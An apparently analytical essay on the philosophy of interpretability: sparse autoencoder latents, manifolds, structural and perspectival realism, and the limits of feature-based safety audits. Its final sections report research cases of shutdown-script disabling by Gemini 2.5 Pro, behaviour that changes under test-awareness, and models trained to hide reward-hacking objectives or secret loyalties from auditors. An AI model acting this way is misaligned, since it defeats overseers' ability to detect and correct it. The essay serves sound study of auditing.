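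Several different sets of latents can span or tile the same manifold equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is why SAEs with different seeds disagree, which fits the finding that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same region of activation space. The manifold's curvature could also explain why steering is unreliable, since pushing along one latent's direction moves the activation off the manifold. To find groups of latents that share a manifold, they looked at which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other. This recovered known manifolds, such as temperature and colour, and a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. It worked better than grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done.

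This helps a realist willing to give up single directions, because different runs would then differ only in their axes. But someone still has to show that the network uses the manifold, and Bhalla and colleagues regard recovering manifolds from SAE latents as a workaround.

### Position stored as size

A circle lies within a plane, so a realist can replace directions with small subspaces and keep the rest of her account. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code for which that doesn't work. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single list of numbers as memory, to repeat sequences of up to nine random tokens drawn from a set of 30.

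Giving each token in each position its own direction would take 270 directions. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers of memory, instead gave each token one direction and stored its position as a magnitude. Suppose token A has the direction (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1), and each position is a tenth the size of the one before. The sequence B, A, B becomes

(0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (0.1, 1.01).

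To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest component, which is B, and subtracts the contribution of that first B. That leaves (0.1, 0.01), so the network outputs A next, and then B again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network can reach each layer only by peeling off the one outside it.

An SAE with one latent for A and one for B would reconstruct this memory exactly, and both labels would be right. But the order of the tokens would be encoded only in the digits of the amounts, 0.1 and 1.01. No direction represents "B in third place", since every direction that picks up the third token also picks up tokens in other positions.

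Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how the network stores a sequence: that it keeps each position in its own subspace, that it keeps each pair of neighbouring tokens in its own subspace, and that it uses an onion representation. For each hypothesis, they tried to swap one or more tokens in the memory and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The table shows how often the network repeated the whole sequence correctly.

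| Size of memory | Position subspaces | Pair subspaces | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

As a control, Csordás and colleagues prevented the onion intervention from learning how the sizes change with position, and its accuracy on the 64-number networks fell to 21%. The onion representation is a clear counterexample to the claim that networks represent everything as directions, but it is much less clear that large models do anything similar. An onion is useful only for reading items back in a fixed order, and the larger networks had linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that language models might also be under pressure to compress, but they didn't test this. The last row of the table is also a problem for anyone who relies on interventions, because the onion intervention works 94%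 of the time on networks that also have a separate subspace for each position.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

If activations contain curved or layered structure that directions miss, some of it should appear in the SAE's reconstruction error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error, which they call dark matter, using several hundred SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

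They looked for the best linear map from the activation to the error. Directions missing from the dictionary would leave error that is roughly linearly predictable. For example, if a toy dictionary has no latent for the third axis, the error is always (0, 0, third entry), which a linear map can compute exactly. Depending on the SAE, a linear map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, typically about half. The size of the error was even more predictable, at 70 to 95% for most layers.

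As dictionaries grew with the number of active latents held fixed, the linear part of the error shrank, while in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as a share of the activations' total variance. If a dictionary misses 20% of the variance and half of that is nonlinear, a larger dictionary of the same kind could reduce the error towards 10% but not much below it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark also trained new SAEs on each part, and these differed only slightly, although the two kinds of error are supposedly distinct. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents' labels were about five percentage points less predictive.

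The nonlinear part of the error may come from the SAE rather than from a nonlinear feature of the network. An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, so it can introduce nonlinear error even when the activations contain only directions. A linear map from the SAE's output predicted half of the nonlinear error, which suggests that the method causes some of it. But replacing the encoder with a stronger search procedure reduced the total error by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder isn't the whole explanation.

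### Knowledge without a feature

Smith's objection to the strong feature hypothesis would hold even if every SAE had zero error. It draws on Dennett's essay "Styles of Mental Representation", which distinguishes explicit from tacit representation. A representation is explicit if some part of the system stands for what is represented, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. Tacit knowledge is only a complex disposition to behave correctly, with no part that stands for what the system knows.

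Dennett argues for tacit knowledge with a regress. Suppose we explain how a player finds a legal chess move by saying that she consults a chessboard in her head. Something then has to find a legal move on the inner board, which is the problem we started with. If she instead consults an inner statement of how knights move, something has to apply the statement. If every step needed another explicit representation, the chain would never end, so at some point the system has to do the right thing without consulting one. Smith later wrote that this argument was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity.

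The argument shows that some knowledge has no feature, but not which knowledge. A realist can reply that the tacit level is just the weights, and that "French" and "deception" are explicit well above it. But high-level knowledge can be tacit too, as chess programs show. Dennett described a programmer who said of a rival's program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was a useful prediction, but nothing in the program was about early queen moves, and the habit emerged from many other rules. Smith's own example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines neural networks with a search through possible continuations. When a long search leads it to a move, the move is explicit at the end, but the reason for it may exist only in the search as a whole.

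Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights. But a bacterium's separate reactions can together make it behave as if it were trying to have as many descendants as possible, even though none of them represents that goal. A model could in principle have a goal in the same way. This is hard to test with SAEs, because we would expect to find no latent for the goal whether the model had a tacit goal or no goal.

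### An integral made of neurons

Even in tiny networks, it can take years to work out what the parts are doing. Lawrence Chan, who helped study how networks combine the elements of a group, gives the example of networks that do addition on a clock. They represent the two inputs as angles α and β and compute cos(α + β), which requires multiplying cosines and sines. In 2023 Chan and his colleagues checked every possible input and concluded that the network's MLP does this multiplication, but they couldn't explain how. Chan then guessed that it used the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, approximating the squares with straight segments.

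Later work gave a different answer. Each neuron i has its own offset φᵢ and computes ReLU(cos(α + φᵢ) + cos(β + φᵢ)). For a possible answer with angle γ, the network multiplies this by cos(γ + 2φᵢ) and adds up the results. With many neurons whose offsets are spread evenly around the circle, the sum is approximately an integral, up to a constant factor:

∫ ReLU(cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ)) cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = (4/3) |cos((α − β)/2)| cos(α + β − γ).

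The right-hand side is largest when γ = α + β, the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one thin slice of an area, like one rectangle in a school exercise that estimates the area under a curve, so it would be pointless to look for the meaning of a single slice. The inputs and the result still lie in low-dimensional subspaces, so the example doesn't contradict linear representation. But it shows that a correct list of what the network represents before and after a step can still leave out how the step works.

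Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights instead, which in principle suits the circle of days well. Moving every day forward by two is a rotation of about 103 degrees, which a single small matrix can perform. A catalogue of latents would list seven separate facts, such as that Monday leads to Wednesday, while one component of the weights would cover them all.

The method has its own uniqueness problem. The small matrix has rank two, meaning that its outputs span a plane, and it can be written as a sum of two rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. Which pieces count as components therefore depends partly on how the researcher measures simplicity. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* tested the method only on toy networks.

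### How far the notion of a feature can stretch

Evidence from SAE error counts against one possible realist reply, that whatever directions miss is noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark added the nonlinear part of the error back into the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on the result. The model's predictions improved by about as much as the size of that part would suggest. Later layers therefore use at least some of it, which they presumably wouldn't if it were noise.

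Her better response is to count manifolds as features. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in 2024 that the important part of the linear representation hypothesis is that the network adds features together and that a feature's strength corresponds to its size, not that features have one dimension. On this version, the circle of days is an ordinary feature that occupies a plane. The hypothesis can still fail, as it does for the onion code, which uses size to store position.

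The danger is that "feature" could come to mean whatever researchers find. A smooth closed curve can pass through any seven points, including the activations for seven unrelated words, so a curve through the days of the week is no evidence of a manifold. To be testable, the claim must specify the number of dimensions, the shape and what the points in between mean. Engels and colleagues' suggestion about the time of day was specific enough for Gupta and colleagues to test, and it did badly. Csordás and colleagues' account of onion representations was also testable because it included a formula for how size changes with position, which failed when they fixed its parameters.

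If a realist responds to each failure by allowing a more complicated shape or a more flexible mapping from activations to features, her claim eventually rules out nothing, as Sutter and colleagues' proof about flexible mappings suggests. She could even say that Dennett's chess program has a feature for early queen moves, spread over all its rules. But if the only evidence for that feature is that the program moves its queen early, the feature is just another name for the behaviour and can't explain it.

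## Positions between realism and instrumentalism

A realist can give up the idea that every feature is a single direction without becoming an instrumentalist. Philosophers of science have developed several positions in between, and four of them have supporters or close counterparts in interpretability research. They are easy to confuse because all four are compatible with the claim that different dictionaries describe the same activations. But they lead to different accounts of one awkward case, a latent that disappears when researchers retrain the SAE even though the subspace that contained it reappears.

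Suppose part of a layer's activation lies in a plane and is equally likely to point in any direction within it. One SAE covers the plane with three latents, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. It needs three because latent activations can't be negative. A second SAE, trained from a different seed, has latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every latent in one SAE is at least 60 degrees from every latent in the other, so their cosine similarity is at most 0.5. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, so no latent recurs. Yet both SAEs describe every activation in the plane exactly, using at most two latents. They also have the same average loss, because rotating the plane by 60 degrees turns one set of latents into the other.

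Suppose the latent at 0 degrees in the first run is labelled "apologies", and the latents at 60 and 300 degrees in the second run are labelled "politeness" and "something has gone wrong". The first SAE represents the activation (1, 0) as 1 unit of "apologies". The second has no apology latent and represents the same activation as 1 unit of "politeness" plus 1 unit of "something has gone wrong", since (0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0).

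Many of GPT-2's unstable latents may be like this, though Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they haven't shown this for all of them. Barez and colleagues likewise think broad clusters of related latents may be more consistent across seeds than individual latents.

### Structural realism

John Worrall revived structural realism in 1989 to reconcile two facts about science. Its theories predict so well that it would be strange if they were badly wrong, but many successful theories of the past described things that don't exist. In the 1820s, for example, Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects, on the assumption that light is a vibration in an elastic ether. For one polarisation, and ignoring a minus sign, the reflected wave's amplitude is

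sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

times that of the incoming wave, where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues inside the glass. Physicists later replaced Fresnel's ether with the electromagnetic field, but exactly the same formula follows from Maxwell's equations. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is and right about its structure.

A structural realist about features believes in the plane and in relations within it, such as which activations lie close together, but not in the individual latents. This view is attractive in the common case because only the plane and these relations survive retraining.

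The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* credits James Ladyman with distinguishing two versions in 1998. The epistemic version says that there may be individual things behind the structure, but we can know only the structure. The ontic version says that structure is what fundamentally exists. Physicists have no obvious experiment to decide between the two, but for the plane, a researcher can look at the weights. If some neuron in the next layer reads the direction at 0 degrees and no neuron reads the others, then there was a fact about individual directions, and the first SAE happened to find it. There would then be something more than the plane, as the epistemic version allows, but contrary to that version, we could know it. If the next layer treats all directions in the plane alike, the ontic version is right about this plane.

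Stemeroff (2022) stresses that structure surviving a change of theory supports realism only if it survives because both theories represent the same reality. Otherwise, one could dismiss its survival, in Stathis Psillos's phrase, as "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Two SAEs that differ only in their seed could preserve the same subspace because of their shared data or loss function.

The subspace also has to be small enough to exclude something. The region that GPT-2's unstable latents share takes up about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so even a random direction has, on average, about 60% of its squared length inside it. A structural realist who believes in such a region is committed to very little. A much smaller subspace, such as the plane that contains the days of the week, makes a better case for her view.

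### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised the most serious problem for structural realism in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's argument that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that claims about structure alone are too easily true. Suppose a structural realist claims that something in a network has the structure of the week, a cycle of seven items. Any seven objects form such a cycle if we list them in any order and say that each one "comes after" the previous one and the first comes after the last. The claim is therefore true of every network with at least seven neurons.

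Philosophers usually state the objection with a device named after Frank Ramsey. A theory's Ramsey sentence is formed by replacing each term for something unobservable with "there is something that". Suppose the theory is that a French feature is active whenever the text is French, and that the model predicts French words whenever the feature is active. Its Ramsey sentence says that there is *some* property which activations have whenever the text is French, and that the model predicts French words whenever they have it. The property of having been produced by French text fits this description. So the sentence is true if French text leads to French predictions and French and other texts don't produce the same activations, even if the theory is otherwise wrong about the inside of the network.

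*Does the Truth of a Ramsey Sentence Reduce to its Observational Consequences?* (2013), a blog post on mathematical philosophy, quotes William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman's general result that if a theory is consistent and all its purely observational consequences are true, then its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided that the domain contains the right number of things. An earlier post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), warns that the Ramsey sentence states more than a number, because it also states that the theory fits the observations. But an instrumentalist already believes that the theory fits the observations, so Ramsey sentence structuralism fails to reach an interesting position between realism and anti-realism, as Ketland summarises the argument in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*.

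In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis replies that Newman never showed that structural claims are uninformative, and that such claims may be the most we can hope for. A more common reply is to restrict which relations count, and two such restrictions are plausible for neural networks.

One reply is that the relations must be causal. If the seven neurons form a cycle only because somebody listed them that way, giving one neuron's value to the next will not move the model's answer forward by a day. When Engels and colleagues moved a point around the weekday circle, the answer did change accordingly. In physics, accepting this reply means giving up the claim that we know only structure, because someone who knows which relations are causal knows more than that. Russell admitted to Newman that he had never really meant to make that claim. The concession matters less for a network, because researchers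 can read the weights and change the activations, so they don't have to infer the causal relations from structure.

The other restriction is that the structure must compress the data. There are 720 ways to arrange seven neurons in a cycle, so specifying one takes about 9.5 bits, and an arbitrary arrangement saves no bits in describing the data. Compressive structure is much scarcer than Newman's kind, and the theorem by Peng and colleagues gives conditions under which only one dictionary of a certain size and sparsity fits the activations. One condition is that no three atoms lie in the same plane, which matters in the common case. Two atoms with non-negative amounts can produce only activations in the wedge between them. So if activations point in every direction within a plane, atoms in that plane can't account for them, and someone who believes in atoms has to look for them outside it.

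The causal restriction is the more important of the two because a compressive pattern may be a property of the text rather than the network. If later layers depend on a plane, however, that plane is part of the network's computation. The restriction lets structural realism survive Newman's objection, but makes it a claim about particular causal relations rather than structure alone.

### Perspectival realism

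Perspectival realists hold that scientific knowledge is true, but always from a standpoint provided by a theory, an instrument or a community. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), Ronald Giere modelled this view on colour vision. Most people have three types of colour-sensitive cell in their eyes and dogs have two, so a red ball on green grass stands out much more to a person than to a dog. Giere thought that both see something about the ball, but that neither sees its one true colour, because colour arises when light from a surface meets a particular kind of eye. Michela Massimi, in *Perspectival Realism* (2022), places more weight on agreement. In her view, communities with different models can identify the same phenomenon, and one community's claims must stand up to assessment by the others.

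For SAEs, this means that "the activation contains an apology" is true from the standpoint of the first dictionary, and "it contains politeness and something having gone wrong" is true from the standpoint of the second. A relativist about dictionaries would agree and add no further requirement, so every dictionary would be right by its own standards, even one with directions picked at random.

A perspectivist needs more than that, perhaps a way to convert one perspective into another, as we can with maps. On a Mercator map, Greenland looks about as large as Africa, which is really about fourteen times larger. Someone who knows the projection can correct for this and get the same areas as someone using a different map, so the map isn't wrong. The two dictionaries for the plane can also be converted into each other, since a coefficient of 1 on apologies becomes exactly 1 on each of the other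 two features. With real SAEs the conversion is only approximate, because each SAE leaves out a different part of the activation. This view isn't relativism, because anyone can check the conversion against the activations and what later layers do with them, which are outside the dictionaries.

Anjan Chakravartty objected in 2010 that this turns perspectivism into ordinary realism. If we know how the ball looks to people and to dogs, and why, then we know some facts about the ball that hold from every standpoint. The objection seems right for the plane. Once a researcher can convert between the dictionaries, she knows where the activation lies, which doesn't depend on either dictionary.

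Treating a random seed as a standpoint is also odd. Nearly all people share human colour vision, and it gives similar results every day, whereas nobody chose the seed and the next one gives a different answer. The design of the SAE is a better candidate. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, about 10% of latents were unstable in an SAE that keeps the 64 largest values, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. Only 0.3% were unstable in an SAE with the ordinary sparsity penalty and about as many active latents. The first design gave a more detailed picture, however, explaining 89% of the variance compared with 83% for the second. On this version of perspectivism, the first design reveals only what its runs have in common about the plane, and the apology latent is more like an artefact of a single run.

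Perspectivism does not help when the disagreement arises within a single dictionary, because both answers come from the same standpoint. In the toy dictionary from earlier, the activation (9, 12, 16) had two exact descriptions, and only one of them included French.

### Pragmatism

Pragmatists judge a description by what people can do with it. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists cope with the brain's complexity by simplifying it, and that the simplifications reflect their aims and techniques as well as the brain. She discusses the "simple cells" of the visual cortex, which textbooks describe as adding up the light in a small patch of the visual field with fixed weights. This description works well for the controlled patterns that researchers show animals in experiments and less well for natural scenes. Chirimuuta compares scientific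 knowledge to touch rather than sight, because the shape a hand feels when it presses on something soft depends partly on the hand.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond thinks philosophers have asked the wrong question about representation. Neuroscientists explain behaviour by saying brain cells represent places or faces. Philosophers assume that these explanations work by attributing a special property to the cells, and then try to define the property. Richmond asks instead what talk of representation enables scientists to do, and answers that it lets them project the structure of something they understand onto something they don't.

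Someone who found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it works would probably think of its voltages as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logical operations, then test whether the circuits behave accordingly. Researchers have studied the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships, in much the same way. When they argue about whether a part represents a particular motion of the moon, they are arguing about which function best models the part, and their work does not depend on whether the device *really* represents the moon. On this account, the dispute over whether a latent stands for apologies is about whether a model built around apologies predicts what the network does.

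Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted a more practical kind of pragmatism. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published around the start of December 2025, reports that over the previous year the team had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems whose solutions would help make advanced AI safe. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, tests that can be run on today's models and stand in for the real goal, and it tries the simplest methods first. When the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After they clarified the prompt, the model always complied, so they did not examine its internal workings.

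*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents its team's work on SAEs as a cautionary tale. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and mostly measured how well they traded reconstruction against sparsity, without knowing what a given error implied about their usefulness. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this proved largely false. It now gives SAEs a lower priority, but this doesn't settle whether features exist. The team also accepts proxy tasks that test understanding, such as making a falsifiable prediction from a hypothesis about a model, and it doesn't ask other researchers to stop trying to reverse-engineer networks.

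Pragmatism has little trouble with a latent that disappears when the dictionary is retrained. If steering with an apology latent does what a researcher wants, she can save the dictionary and never retrain it. Pragmatism has more trouble explaining why the latent works if no fact makes it correct. Van Fraassen gave a Darwinian explanation for the success of our scientific theories, which is that scientists discarded the ones that failed. Applied to latents, this explains why researchers have tools that passed past tests, but not why a particular tool passed or why anyone should expect it to pass the next test.

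In the plane, both tools work because they make the same change to the activation, and the later layers respond to that change. Adding 1 of the apology latent changes the activation by (1, 0), and so does adding 1 each of politeness and something having gone wrong. A realist would accept this explanation too. Richmond's beach example is similar. A circuit whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if a high voltage means 1, and an OR gate if a high voltage means 0. Both descriptions are useful because they match the circuit's causal structure. Richmond may call his account realist because pragmatism about labels is compatible with realism about whatever makes them useful.

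*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) applies pragmatism to the network instead of the researcher. The American pragmatist John Dewey held that ideas should be tested by their consequences. Beckmann and Queloz point out that training tests features in this way, since a language model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if this helps it predict text. But whether it has learned that distinction is an ordinary matter of fact about the network.

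Someone who judges tools only by results can also choose the wrong results to measure. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, calls the approach "quietly broken" and criticises the habit of measuring success by a downstream metric. Google DeepMind's researchers recognise the danger and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but fail on real deception.

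It is hard to judge how useful a feature is without making claims about what is true of the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers then subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The vector was useful, but 8% is a good estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test only if subtracting the vector removed the suspicion and changed little else. That condition is a claim about what the vector does inside the model.

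### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Kenny Peng, who led the work on atoms, has also argued for a division of labour that makes unreliable latents less of a problem. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) observes that the disappointing results with SAEs come from tasks in which the researcher chooses a concept in advance and uses the SAE to detect it or steer with it. In one comparison it cites, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on latents did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. That is understandable, since an SAE computes its latents from the activations and can't add information. The encouraging results come from tasks in which nobody knows the concept beforehand.

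For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on headlines. She can train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, pick out the latents that predict clicks and have a language model describe them. Or she may want to know how a model writes a rhyme. One study gave a model a first line ending in "grab it" and found that a latent for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance, and interventions confirmed it.

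An unreliable latent can still be useful for generating hypotheses, because the researcher can test the concept without it. If a latent leads her to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, she can label the headlines for surprise and check. Her result then doesn't depend on whether the latent responds to every surprising headline or would reappear with another seed. A monitor or steering method built on the same latent would still be affected by these faults.

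This advice suits the vanishing latent well, because researchers can take apologies as a hypothesis from the first SAE, and politeness and trouble from the second, then test each one. The drawback is that a single run may miss the concept that matters, which is a reason to train several. The two examples also need different tests. The headline hypothesis is about readers, so it can be true even if the latent corresponds to nothing in any network, whereas only an experiment on the model can support the rhyming hypothesis, which is about the model itself. Peng, Movva and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs will also become good at acting on known concepts.

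### Pluralism

Pluralists hold that several decompositions of the same network can be correct, and that the choice between them depends on the purpose. Pluralism differs from pragmatism because pluralists consider the decompositions true as well as useful, and from perspectivism because a researcher could accept all of them from a single standpoint.

Williams and colleagues defend pluralism against the hope of "carving neural networks at their joints", a metaphor from Plato. They compare decompositions to organs and molecules, and argue that mechanisms are nested. A neuron's firing can explain behaviour, and the opening and closing of ion channels can in turn explain the firing. Which level matters most depends on the researcher's goal, so someone who wants to control a model's outputs may need a different decomposition from someone who wants to detect deception.

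Pluralism needs a limit, or every dictionary will be correct for some purpose. Williams and colleagues mention a framework called causal abstraction, which can supply one. Roughly, a high-level description of a network is correct if changing a variable in the description has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. A description in terms of "algebra" and one in terms of "mathematics" could both meet this standard, but one in terms of randomly chosen directions probably wouldn't.

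Pluralism works well for dictionaries of different sizes, because a coarse one suits one job and a fine one another. But purpose can't explain why both SAEs for the plane are right, since they had the same size, data and purpose. A pluralist can say that they are two notations for one fact, like the AND gate and the OR gate, which is the structural realist's answer. Or she can say that one of them fits the later layers better, in which case only that one is correct at that level of detail.

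### A review of what researchers assume

In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) tried to identify which of these positions machine-learning researchers implicitly hold. Culcu searched four databases for papers published between 2005 and 2025 that discuss what neural networks represent and have about 20 citations a year. Successive screenings narrowed the results to 27 papers, then ten, then five. Culcu analyzed each of the five using three questions.

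1. Does the paper treat parts of the network, such as neurons, as things in their own right or only as nodes in a web of relations?
2. Does it treat structure as something that researchers discover or as something that design and training impose?
3. If researchers discover the structure, is it a pattern in particular data or an abstract mathematical object?

Three papers were classified as structural idealism, the view that structures are human constructs we impose on experience to organise and predict it. One was classified as eliminative structuralism, the view that only structures exist, and one as non-eliminative structuralism, the view that structures are abstract objects and that entities exist but get their identity from their place in a structure. None was classified as structural realism. Culcu concludes that the field has overwhelmingly adopted a pragmatic and instrumentalist outlook.

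The evidence is much too thin for that. If the five papers were a random sample and a fifth of all such papers were structural realist, the chance of finding none would still be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The sample wasn't random, because Culcu chose papers that a single researcher could follow without specialist knowledge. Culcu also did all the classifying alone. The five papers are about interpretability in general, methods for it, machine learning and realism, reasoning with ontologies, and reinforcement learning. Judging by their subjects, none is a study of probes or SAEs.

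The classification is also debatable. Culcu counts Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* as idealist partly because Lipton says that people want interpretations to serve goals they struggle to formalise. A realist could agree with that remark, since it is about why people ask for explanations. Ladyman's ontic structural realism, which holds that structure is what fundamentally exists, would presumably count as eliminative structuralism in this scheme, so the count of zero for structural realism is weaker evidence that the view is absent than it seems. The three questions are useful for reading a paper, but nobody has yet used them to show what interpretability researchers believe.

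The four positions compare as follows on the claims that realists and instrumentalists dispute.

| Position | Existence | Uniqueness | Use by the network | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural realism | Subspaces and relations exist; single latents may not | The subspace is unique, but its axes need not be | Essential, because without it Newman's objection succeeds | They describe places in a subspace, not separate units |
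| Perspectival realism | Units exist as a given method reveals them | No, but results from different methods must convert into each other | A check from outside the dictionary has to show it | True from a standpoint, and open to error within it |
| Pragmatism | No commitment | No; the best dictionary is the one that suits the task | It matters when the task depends on it | Good if they help people predict, control or discover |
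| Pluralism | Several sets of units exist | No; several dictionaries are correct | Each correct dictionary must match the effects of interventions | Several can be true of the same activation |

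## What each position allows a safety audit to conclude

Suppose an auditor is deciding whether a new language model is safe to release. She has an SAE for one of its layers, with one latent labeled "planning to deceive". If the latent is active while the model writes a report, she may conclude that the model is planning to deceive the reader. If the latent is never active during the audit, she may conclude that the model has no such plans. If she removes the latent and the model stops deceiving people in tests, she may conclude that it no longer tends to deceive. These conclusions depend on different claims about what the SAE has found, so someone can accept one and reject the others.

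### Presence, absence and removal

The inference from presence needs the label to be right about the case at hand. A latent that tracks deception as a topic would be active on a spy novel, and its label would score well in the usual tests, but its activity wouldn't be evidence about the model's own plans. The claim of use must also hold, because a plan has to affect what the model writes. The auditor can find a relevant latent without a complete dictionary. Her dictionary also doesn't need to be the only good one, as long as the others describe the same activation in terms that don't contradict it.

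An auditor can infer that a model has no harmful plan from the absence of an active feature for one only if the set of features is complete. The plan could be represented in a layer without an SAE, or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Its feature could also be mislabelled as something harmless, such as "polite phrasing", so every label has to be right, not only the alarming ones. And a tacit tendency, like the chess program's habit of getting its queen out early, might have no feature at all.

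An auditor can infer from removing a deception latent that the network won't deceive only if the network uses that latent and nothing else in it can produce the same behaviour. Ablation normally leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so whatever the SAE missed about deception remains. Other components may also take over, as the backup attention heads do in GPT-2. A drop in deception during tests is good evidence about the tested situations, but the auditor wants to know about situations she hasn't tried.

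### Checking every feature for safety

The most ambitious safety plan based on features, known as enumerative safety, relies on showing that a model lacks certain features. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2022 that researchers could rule out behaviour such as deliberate deception by listing all of a model's features.

1. The list contains every feature of the model.
2. Each label correctly describes what its feature does.
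3. No feature on the list is dangerous, alone or in combination with others.
4. Everything the model does comes from its features.
5. So the model will not do anything dangerous.

Premises 1 and 4 together mean that the list of features is complete. Templeton and colleagues thought that even their largest dictionary was orders of magnitude short of a complete set, but Ronge and colleagues point out that Templeton's team never precisely defined a complete set. Without that definition, nobody could tell when the list was finished.

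Premise 2 is hard to satisfy because the lists are so long. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents. Even if 99.9% of these were labeled correctly, about 12,000 labels would be wrong, and a single wrong label could hide a dangerous feature.

Premise 3 is harder to check than it looks because features that are harmless alone may be harmful together. For example, a model that combines a feature for "this test keeps failing" with one for "nobody will read this file" might fake a test result. To check every pair among twelve million latents, an audit would have to examine about 70 trillion combinations.

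### How much silence is worth

An auditor who can't prove that a tendency is absent may still learn something from silence. Suppose she starts with a 10% probability that the model has a hidden tendency to deceive. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that the dictionary contains a latent for it, a 0.8 chance that the latent's label is right and a 0.7 chance that it is active at some point in the audit. The audit then detects the tendency with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.28 and misses it with a probability of 0.72. If we ignore false alarms for now, the probability of a hidden tendency after a silent audit is

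(0.1 × 0.72) / (0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9) = 0.072 / 0.972 ≈ 0.074.

So silence lowers the probability only from 10% to about 7.4%. With a complete dictionary it would fall to about 4.7%, and with perfect labels as well, to 3.2%. No dictionary could lower it further, because there is a 30% chance that nothing in the audit brings out the tendency.

The 0.5 may be too high. Korznikov and colleagues reported that SAEs recovered only 9% of the features planted in artificial activations. With 0.09 in place of 0.5, silence would lower the probability only to 9.5%. Training more dictionaries could help, since silence from five independent ones, each with the original chances, would lower the probability to about 3.8%. But dictionaries trained on the same activations tend to find the same common features, so they probably miss many of the same rare ones.

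Inferring that a model has the tendency because the latent activates depends more on the false alarm rate. If the latent would activate in 2% of audits of a model without the tendency, activation raises the probability that the model has the tendency from 10% to about 61%. If it would activate in 10% of such audits, the probability rises to only 24%.

### Audits of models with planted tendencies

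In a real audit nobody knows these chances, but researchers can estimate the overall detection rate by planting a tendency in a model and asking someone else to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

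Human teams can play such a game only once, so Anthropic repeated it with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability and semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, were both key to success. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers used the same model to develop the agent.

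In one run, the interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model's behaviour. The conclusion would hold even if the label that prompted the suspicion had been wrong, so using latents this way requires very little realism about them.

In AuditBench, a larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another language model to generate many varied prompts, and raised the success rate to between 52% and 58% without looking inside the audited model.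 SAEs gave little benefit overall.

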